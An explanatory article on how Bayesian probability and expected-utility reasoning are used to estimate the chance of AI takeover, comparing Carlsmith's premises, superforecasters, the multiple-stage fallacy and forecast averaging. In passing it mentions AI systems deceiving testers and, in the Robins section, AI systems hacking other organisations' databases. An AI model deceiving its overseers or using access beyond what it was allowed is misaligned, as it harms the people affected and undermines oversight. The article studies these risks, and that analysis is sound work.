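# Bayesian reasoning about AI takeover and doomsday, and how it reaches extreme conclusions

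## Probability, evidence and expected value

Bayesian reasoning is a method of expressing beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. A person who uses it chooses between actions by considering how good or bad each possible outcome is and how likely it is. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. Doctors and statisticians apply it to ordinary questions, and some philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters also use it to estimate whether artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. In September 2026, their practice of assigning probabilities to extinction reached a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views for a resignation post in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, accused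 the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives.

People have reasoned this way from ordinary-looking premises to extreme conclusions, such as that humanity will probably end soon, or that a tiny chance of preventing disaster outweighs every more immediate duty. Judging these arguments requires a few tools from probability and decision theory.

### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow would regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Bayes' theorem relates a person's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, called the prior, to their credence afterwards, called the posterior.

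*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works through a medical test example. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The problem is to find the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick.

In a group of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. The test is positive for 18 of the sick patients and 24 of the healthy ones, so 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are sick, which is 43%. It is easy to answer 90% instead, but that is the share of sick patients who test positive.

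Odds give the same answer with less work. The prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 3:4, and three parts out of seven is again 43%. In general, for a hypothesis H and evidence e:

P(H | e) / P(not H | e) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)]

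Here P(e | H) means the probability of e given that H is true. In its odds form, Bayes' theorem states that posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. To prove this, we divide P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e) by the same equation for not-H, which cancels P(e).

How strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. A symptom that 90% of sick people show is no evidence of the disease if 90% of healthy people show it too. Likewise, if a safe AI system and a deceptive one would both behave well while someone is watching, good behaviour under observation barely changes the odds between them.

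A test that can raise a credence must also be able to lower it. In the clinic example, 10% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones test negative, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1:7 and lowers the odds of sickness to 1:28, or about 3%. Before the test, the chance of a positive result is 42% and of a negative 58%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by those chances, is exactly the 20% the doctor started with. So a person who expects next year's news, on balance, to raise their credence in catastrophe has made a mistake and should raise it now.

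A second positive from an independent test would multiply the odds by 3 again, to 9:4, or 69%. A second reading of the same faulty sample would add almost no evidence, and a doctor who multiplied by 3 anyway would become more confident than the evidence justifies. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics guide, recommends taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition and make the strength of evidence easier to grasp. Thirteen independent results, each as strong as that positive test, would raise a probability of one in a million to slightly better than even.

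People who see the same evidence and agree on its strength can still reach very different conclusions if their priors differ. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% moves to about 3%, while someone who starts at 50% moves to 75%. The clinic can get its prior by counting patients, but nobody has a count of civilizations that built machines smarter than themselves. People arguing about AI have to get their priors some other way, and much of their disagreement may come from those priors.

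### Expected value and expected utility

A probability alone does not settle what to do, because the stakes also matter. It is reasonable to go ahead with a picnic despite a 10% chance of rain, but not to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The standard way to account for the stakes is to calculate the expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

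Suppose a woman with $10,000 in savings can bet on one toss of a fair coin. She would gain $10,000 on heads and lose $8,000 on tails. The expected value of the bet is half of $10,000 minus half of $8,000, a gain of $1,000. She may still sensibly refuse, because losing most of her savings would hurt her more than doubling them would help.

Expected utility can account for this. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how strongly a person prefers it. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth grows with its logarithm. On that proposal, using base 10, the woman's present $10,000 has a utility of 4, $20,000 has a utility of 4.30 and $2,000 has a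 utility of 3.30. The toss therefore has an expected utility of 3.80, which is less than the 4 she has now, so she should keep her money even though the toss would raise her expected dollars.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One of these conditions, continuity, applies to choices involving a terrible outcome, a middling one and a good one. It requires that, at some probability, the person is indifferent between getting the middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble between the terrible and the good. Someone who accepts continuity cannot treat extinction as infinitely bad, because they must be willing to accept a small enough risk of it for an ordinary benefit.

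The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose rational means to one's ends. It sets out four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Arguments about AI catastrophe face at least two of these, since the stakes may have no obvious upper limit and the probabilities are far from precise.

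A utility function is bounded if no outcome, however good or bad, has a value beyond some fixed limit. The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so for any tiny probability there is a prize large enough to make up for it. If someone offers the woman a one-in-a-million chance at a sum in dollars written as a 1 followed by ten million zeros, the chance is worth about 10 units to her, and by her own utility function she should pay $9,999 of her $10,000 for the ticket. On a scale that runs only from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million chance of any prize can add at most a millionth to expected utility, which is why some philosophers turn to bounded utility when the stakes become extreme. It is natural for the value of money to level off, but whether the value of human lives does too is a moral question, and anyone who gives the billionth life saved the same weight as the first will say that it does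 not.

### What "doom" refers to

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. This second definition is based on one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002. Bostrom's version, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

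Defining existential catastrophe as human extinction is too simple. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the definition would have to specify early extinction. It would also leave out futures with survivors that seem about as bad. A war might leave a remnant at subsistence level from which advanced civilization never re-emerges, or technology might make a dictatorship permanent. On roughly the definition Greaves favours, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50% or 90%. By that standard, even a takeover that ended in human extinction might not qualify, if the machines went on to create great numbers of beings whose lives went well.

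An AI takeover could happen without killing anyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no meaningful influence over civilization's direction. These outcomes can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count the same scenario twice.

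P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, where its earliest known use dates from 2009. It has never had a settled meaning. Some people use it to mean human extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

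The choice of which outcome counts as doom can more than double an estimate even when the beliefs behind it stay the same. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period. The 46% includes takeover, mass death from other causes such as war, and 15 percentage points for other disasters such as a permanent dystopia. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists only the 46% among individual estimates of extinction risk, though it warns just below the list that definitions of doom vary.

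Different deadlines make forecasts as hard to compare as different events do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Axios set this beside the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction and has no deadline, so the two men could hold identical beliefs. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. If the danger stayed constant from year to year, which is a crude assumption, 10% per decade would compound to 27% over thirty years, and Hubinger would be more worried than Hinton even though their figures look similar.

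Even careful surveys can produce inconsistent probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked one group of AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked another group how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more probable. The two groups were different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but one person could not coherently give both answers.

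A p(doom) figure can also depend on unstated conditions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several possible meanings, including death within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), assuming it does arrive. If two people both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving this decade and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, one may report 20%, which assumes AGI arrives, and the other 10%, which includes the chance that it doesn't. A commenter on King's post gave an example with a larger gap, in which Alice says 90% and Bob says 5% because only Alice counts permanent disempowerment as doom, although both consider it very likely and neither expects mass killing.

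Matching estimates can also mislead, because people may mean different things by "doom". *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom), one of whom expects machines to strip humans for their atoms while the other expects a slow loss of influence during which everyone might live very well. Preventing these two futures plausibly takes different measures. A probability of doom becomes usable once the person giving it specifies the event, the deadline and any conditions.

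### From a belief to an act

An argument that someone should do something about AI catastrophe has five linked parts: a hypothesis about what might happen, the probability that it is true, the stakes if it is, a proposed act, and the chance that the act makes a difference.

People most often skip the fourth, the difference-making probability, which is the chance that a given act changes whether the catastrophe happens. It is separate from p(doom). If a person's credence in extinction is 10%, and a research programme would lower it to 9.9999% and never backfires, the programme has a one in a million chance of changing the outcome. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives saved in expectation. If the credence were 50% and the programme lowered it by the same amount, the expected number would still be 8,000. A high p(doom) leaves more room for an act to help, but it isn't evidence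 that any available act does.

The act must also cause the difference. Greaves describes a world dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they discovered the secret, their credence in a ruined future would rise sharply, but the discovery would not have caused the ruin, and suppressing it would not avert the catastrophe.

Eight thousand lives is already a lot for one programme, and counting everyone who might be born later multiplies that figure by an amount that depends on how many future people one assumes. Greaves uses this reasoning to argue that existential catastrophes would be so large that reducing their probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value, in which case the work should plausibly be a top priority.

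An extreme conclusion can arise at any of the five links. Someone may show that AI could cause severe disruption and then talk about extinction, which is a much stronger hypothesis. Counting the same evidence twice can push a probability toward 1, and multiplying many badly estimated probabilities can push it toward 0. If value has no upper limit, the stakes can outweigh any probability, however small. People who are right about the danger can badly overestimate their power to affect it, or dismiss a small chance of helping that was worth taking. Someone who gets all of this right still has to compare the proposed act with the alternatives and consider what would be lost by acting if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

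## Estimating the chance of AI takeover step by step

With no past AI takeovers to count, people often break a takeover into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This holds exactly, whether or not the events influence one another. The hard part is estimating the later factors, because they apply to a world where events the estimator may have thought unlikely have already happened.

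### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

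He estimated a 65% chance that building APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. If it is, he estimated an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do the same work without planning or strategic awareness.

The next premise, about alignment, is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this premise a 40% probability. He expects a perfectly aligned system to be very difficult to build. But a system may be safe enough if it behaves well in the situations it encounters, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceives its testers.

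Given all that, he thought it 65% likely that deployed systems would seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and 40% likely that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of a takeover, and people would have strong reasons to correct course after a disaster of that size. He gave 95% to the final premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

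Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Even if the first premise were certain, the original product would rise only to 7.9%, so faster AI progress can't account for the whole increase.

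### Where the superforecasters part from him

In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The table shows their combined estimate for each premise beside the report's original estimate, and the running product after each step.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
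|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Nearly everyone permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

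The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three premises is twice his. They think the technology will probably exist, and that if it does, dangerous systems that are tempting to deploy probably will too. But he gives the last three premises together a probability of 25%, while they give 0.5%, about fifty times lower. They expect people to contain the damage, and they doubt that losing control to AI would necessarily ruin the future.

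The superforecasters' overall probability was 1%, although their six combined figures multiply to 0.2%. Combining a group's answers before multiplying can produce a gap like this. If one forecaster gives each of two premises 90% and another gives each 10%, the average for each premise is 50%, and the product of the averages is 25%, whereas the average of the two forecasters' products (81% and 1%) is 41%.

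In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems, which need to beat humans only at some important tasks. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The report's author did not change his views much in response, because he had not found the written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about events this far off.

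Twelve earlier reviewers had given overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher Thorstad, who has since published a fuller case against the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He criticizes the idea of instrumental convergence, that power helps with so many different goals that most capable agents will seek it. He accepts that power is useful for most goals, but points out that money is useful to him too, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument needs agents that would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and he argues that the leading arguments fail to show that agents would go that far.

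He also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by telling it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to give everyone tumours for research and explained why that would be wrong. This shows that a language model can interpret an instruction sensibly, but its answers in a chat are weak evidence of what an agent would do in pursuit of a goal.

In his earlier review, Thorstad gave the alignment premise a probability of 0.1% and the disempowerment premise 0.5%. Those two estimates account for almost all of his extreme result. The objection that nobody has established a premise is a good reason to give it a lower probability, but someone could fully accept the objection and still think the premise 20% likely.

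### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

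- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default (70%).
- Researchers find better alignment methods in time (70%).
- AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60%).
- Even a superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

A catastrophe happens only if all five fail, which gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger considers this alarmingly high and wants the world to do far more about it. He also puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8%.

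Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote a long reply. One of his complaints is that the estimate and the book address different questions. The book's thesis is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, so a world that survives by banning the technology is consistent with their argument. Without the two escapes of never building dangerous AI or shutting it down, the blogger's remaining numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. This is above the 5% that Harms treats as the minimum, conditional on superintelligence, for someone who is neither overconfident nor uninformed.

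The reply's main objection is that the estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky coined this term for splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying poor estimates of each, which gives a misleadingly low probability. He identified three sources of error: people don't update enough on the earlier steps, forget other routes to the same outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities.

### Failing to update on earlier steps

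Suppose that a catastrophe needs five steps, and each looks 50% likely when considered alone. Naive multiplication gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that the 50% comes from uncertainty between two models of the world. In one model, institutions are careless and AI is hard to control, and each step has a 90% chance. In the other, people handle new technology competently, and each step has a 10% chance. The two models are equally likely, and within each the steps are independent. The probability that all five steps happen is then

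0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

or about 30%, ten times the naive answer.

The chain rule gives the same result if we update properly after each step. Each step that happens is nine times more probable under the dangerous model, so it multiplies the odds of that model by 9. The first step raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 and the chance of the second step from 50% to 82%. The chances of the last three steps are 89%, 90% and 90%. Multiplying 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90% gives 30% again. Someone who noticed the connection but raised each later step only to 60% would get 6.5%, which is still far too low.

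Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said in advance that his estimates explicitly assumed the earlier ways of avoiding disaster had failed. He contrasted his case with the forecaster Nate Silver's argument about Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination, where a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very probably pass the rest. He also noted that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities, so a long, detailed story seems more likely than it is.

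Harms answers that intending to condition on a failure doesn't guarantee doing it. The blogger expects better alignment methods to succeed partly because developers can direct AI systems' drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want. But that stage of the estimate assumes reinforcement learning has already failed to make the systems safe, so he is counting the same reason for hope twice. This criticism seems right. If the failure of ordinary training should lower the chance of finding another method in time from 70% to 40%, the estimate doubles to 5.2%.

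Another of his criticisms is weaker. For a dangerous AI to be shut down, it must be frightening, and people must notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms borrows the blogger's remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three, and concludes that 60% for the whole stage is far too confident. But people who have noticed the danger and united against it are more likely to win, and having just fought an AI would make them more likely to ban the technology. Multiplying five 80% guesses ignores these connections between the steps, which is the same error he criticizes.

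Carlsmith discussed the problem in his report and tried to condition each estimate on the earlier premises. He wrote that the chance of trillion-dollar damage rises a lot if we assume developers have strong incentives and alignment is hard. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to the alignment problem, and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale, and these again multiply to about 5%. As he admits, the check is weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

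Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises are positive. This is what we would expect if a general view of the world, such as how well institutions respond to danger, shaped all of a person's answers. But there were only a dozen reviewers, and a pattern across people doesn't prove that any one of them made a mistake in conditioning one premise on the others.

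### Other routes and cautious numbers

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives the probability that all six are true, but a catastrophe could happen even if some are false. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive. He adds a percentage point or two to cover such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using obedient AI to do terrible things.

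The omission is probably modest for takeover itself, since most takeover scenarios involve someone building capable systems that turn out to be misaligned. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, multiplied his own probabilities for the six premises and got 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

The missing routes matter more for the 2.6% estimate. Harms mentions misuse, a single rogue system holding humanity hostage with a weapon, and a gradual loss of influence as people hand more work to machines. Bentham's Bulldog counts other dangers from AI in a separate 8% estimate. If the two figures don't overlap, his total for catastrophe caused by AI is about 11%, and the 2.6% alone greatly understates how worried he is.

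Caution about individual steps also lowers the final estimate. Most people hesitate to give a step 97% because it sounds arrogant, while 80% feels like a safe way to sound confident. Multiplying six steps at 80% gives an overall probability of 26%, compared with 83% if each step gets 97%. Someone who refuses to go above 80% on any of the six steps has therefore ruled out an overall probability above 26% before looking at the evidence.

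Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end figures for his premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Steps that each had a 61% chance would produce his original 5%, while 86% each would produce 40%. The difference between 61% and 86% is easy to miss in a discussion of any single premise. (Averaging over a range of figures for each premise is a different remedy, and he found that it narrowed the results somewhat.)

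Cautious numbers can still be right. His 40% for the alignment premise reflects real uncertainty about how hard the problem is, and replacing it with 95% to avoid a fallacy would introduce a different error. The bias can also favour pessimism. Harms imagines someone who splits the next hundred years into separate years and gives humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, which implies a 63% chance that everyone dies.

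None of these objections refutes the chain rule. If a takeover requires several things to happen, anyone who estimates its probability directly must still account for all of them, but without a list of premises, readers can't see the judgments involved. Carlsmith makes this point in his own defence, adding that a bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better. Harms would use two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. That leaves fewer chances to get a conditional probability wrong, but someone who answers "20%" to the second question still has to explain where the number came from.

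### Survival as the outcome that needs many steps

An argument is conjunctive if the outcome requires all of its conditions to hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies the six-premise report as conjunctive and a 2022 essay by Soares, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, as disjunctive. Soares argues that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Researchers must learn to align very powerful systems, developers must use what the researchers learn, and nobody else may release a dangerous system in the meantime. Failure at any of these points could be enough for catastrophe.

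Framing can reverse the answer. Suppose five requirements each look 50% likely. Naively multiplying their probabilities gives a 3% chance of doom if doom needs all five, but a 97% chance if survival does. Correlation weakens both results. With the same two models of the world, one giving each requirement a 90% chance and the other 10%, the chance of meeting all five requirements for survival is 30%, so the chance of doom falls from 97% to 70%.

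Pessimists can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too. Suppose that safety requires solving 24 separate problems and that each has a 95% chance of being solved. Multiplying these naively gives only a 29% chance of survival. To reach 90% overall, someone would have to give each problem a 99.6% chance, which few people would dare to do. But the problems may share a solution. Image generators learned to draw hands, birds, shadows and composition by the same method, although an engineer could once have argued that each was a hard problem and that no program would ever master them all. Their developers could throw away thousands of bad pictures along the way, though, while a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

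In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) assigned his own probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in the three-premise version of the report. They multiply to 77%, which he thought was too low, partly because he might not have allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. He used a conjunctive argument with the same number of steps, so neither the framing nor the step count explains why he got 77% when the original answers gave 5%. The largest gap is on the last premise, catastrophic disempowerment, to which he gave 95% and Carlsmith gave 20%.

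This gap comes from a disagreement about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares expects that an AI able to reason deeply enough could design weapons, such as microscopic machines, that kill everyone at once, and that a design that is 90% finished would give far less than 90% of the power. In his comments on the same page, Carlsmith objects that technologies usually start out poor and improve. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years more work.

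The right framing depends on whether AI systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. If they do, people can miss a problem, suffer for it and then fix it, so survival doesn't require every safeguard to work the first time. If a system can go from harmless to unstoppable without an intermediate stage, a single failure may be fatal, and the disjunctive framing fits better.

The number of developers also matters. Lifland objected that a list of steps to catastrophe leads readers to imagine one system or group of systems, when lasting safety requires that no developer anywhere releases a system that takes over. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one release is about 40%. A release would be catastrophic only if nobody could contain the system. Other AI systems might help contain it, so having more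 developers may also mean having more defenders.

### One author, eleven claims and a sixfold increase

Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, listed eleven claims that people make when they reject AI doom. He argues that anyone who thinks doom is unlikely must accept at least one of them. In June 2025, the blogger Liam Robins assigned each claim a probability and arrived at a p(doom) of 2.76%. Fourteen months later, he went through the same list again in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

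| Claim | First version, June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| Development is safe, and its pace manageable (two claims, merged) | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| Aligning superintelligence is tractable | 20% | 20% |
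| Once it is aligned, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| Believing in AI doom is bad reasoning | no figure | no figure |

Robins changed his estimate for conquest early. He treats 25% as his existing view in the 2026 post, and Shapira's show notes record that he had already revised his headline figure to 3.38% by 23 June 2025. He made the other three changes in the following year. Rapid progress in AI agents and mathematics made him more confident that AGI would come by 2040. He became less hopeful that intelligence brings goodness after AI systems took actions that they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. Those actions are also relevant to Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o, since a system can evidently give the right moral answer and still act against it.

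He became more optimistic about safe development, which he had redefined to mean that people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. A series of alarming but limited incidents had attracted attention from companies and governments, which suggested to him that dangers would emerge gradually enough for people to respond.

These three changes partly cancelled out. The probability he got from the claims alone, which he calls his inside view, rose from about 37.5% to 42.2%. His headline figure rose much further because he changed what he did with the inside view afterwards.

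In 2025 he had multiplied the 37.5% by three "Bayes factors", another name for likelihood ratios. They were 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk low, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. Their product is 0.09, which brought the probability down to 3.38%. But likelihood ratios should multiply odds, and he had applied them to a probability. By his method, even someone certain of doom would have ended up at 9%. Applied correctly, the same factors reduce odds of 0.6 to 0.054, which is a probability of 5.1%.

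In 2026 Robins dropped the discounts for failed prophecies and for unworried insiders. He still deferred partly to superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.88% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. That is a different event from the one he was estimating. He weighted their figure at 60% and his own at 40%, which produced an estimate of 17.42%.

If he had kept his old inside view and changed only the method, he would have reached 15.5%. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points between 3.38% and 17.42% came from the new way of combining his view with other people's, and about 2 came from what he had learned about the eleven claims. He calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. With a weight of 80%, which he says he gave superforecasters the year before, the same beliefs about AI would have given him a p(doom) of 9.1%.

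## Averaging over uncertain estimates

Robins combined two estimates, 0.88% and 42.2%, into 17.42% by taking a weighted average of the probabilities. Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, multiplies odds together instead of adding probabilities. With the same weights, it would have given him 4.9%. The choice of method matters whenever estimates vary widely, as they do for AI takeover.

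### Three averages of one range

Suppose a person thinks the risk of takeover is 0.1%, 1% or 40%, depending on which of three equally likely theories about AI is right. The mean is a third of the total, or 13.7%. The median, or middle value, is 1%. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the three together and take the cube root:

(0.001/0.999 × 0.01/0.99 × 0.4/0.6)^(1/3) = 0.0189

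Odds of 0.0189 are a probability of about 1.9%.

The mean is this person's probability that a takeover happens. If there were 300 planets and each theory were true on 100 of them, AI would take over an average of 0.1 planets in the first group, 1 in the second and 40 in the third. That makes 41.1 out of 300, or 13.7%. People who don't know which group their planet is in should use 13.7% for any bet that depends only on whether a takeover happens.

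A median of 1% means the risk is as likely to be above 1% as below it. If the highest estimate rose from 40% to 90%, the median would still be 1%, but the probability of takeover would more than double.

The geometric mean of odds is mainly a way of pooling forecasts from different people, and it gives extreme forecasts more influence than the ordinary mean does. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against it with an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add to only 97.5%. The ordinary mean gives each event a third.

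Commenters on the essay reply that the geometric mean does better in practice. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the mean. One commenter also simulated experts who look at the same unfolding evidence at different times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that favours extreme forecasts does better. But these results don't justify using the geometric mean for the three theories about AI, because exactly one of those theories is right, and in that situation the mean is correct.

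### Bates's 1.6%

The choice of average has a large effect in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises into six stages between the invention of AGI and an existential catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, then asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each stage given the earlier ones. Multiplying the average answers for the six stages gave 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

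Bates then ran a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The results had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. About half of them were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the danger.

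The essay explains that high and low answers don't cancel out when we multiply them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% can't raise that. This is a good explanation of why most of the simulated results are low. It doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is low, because for independent quantities X and Y the mean of the product equals the product of the means:

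E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the other. The four possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their median is 16%, but their mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. Uncertainty about the steps lowers the median without changing the mean.

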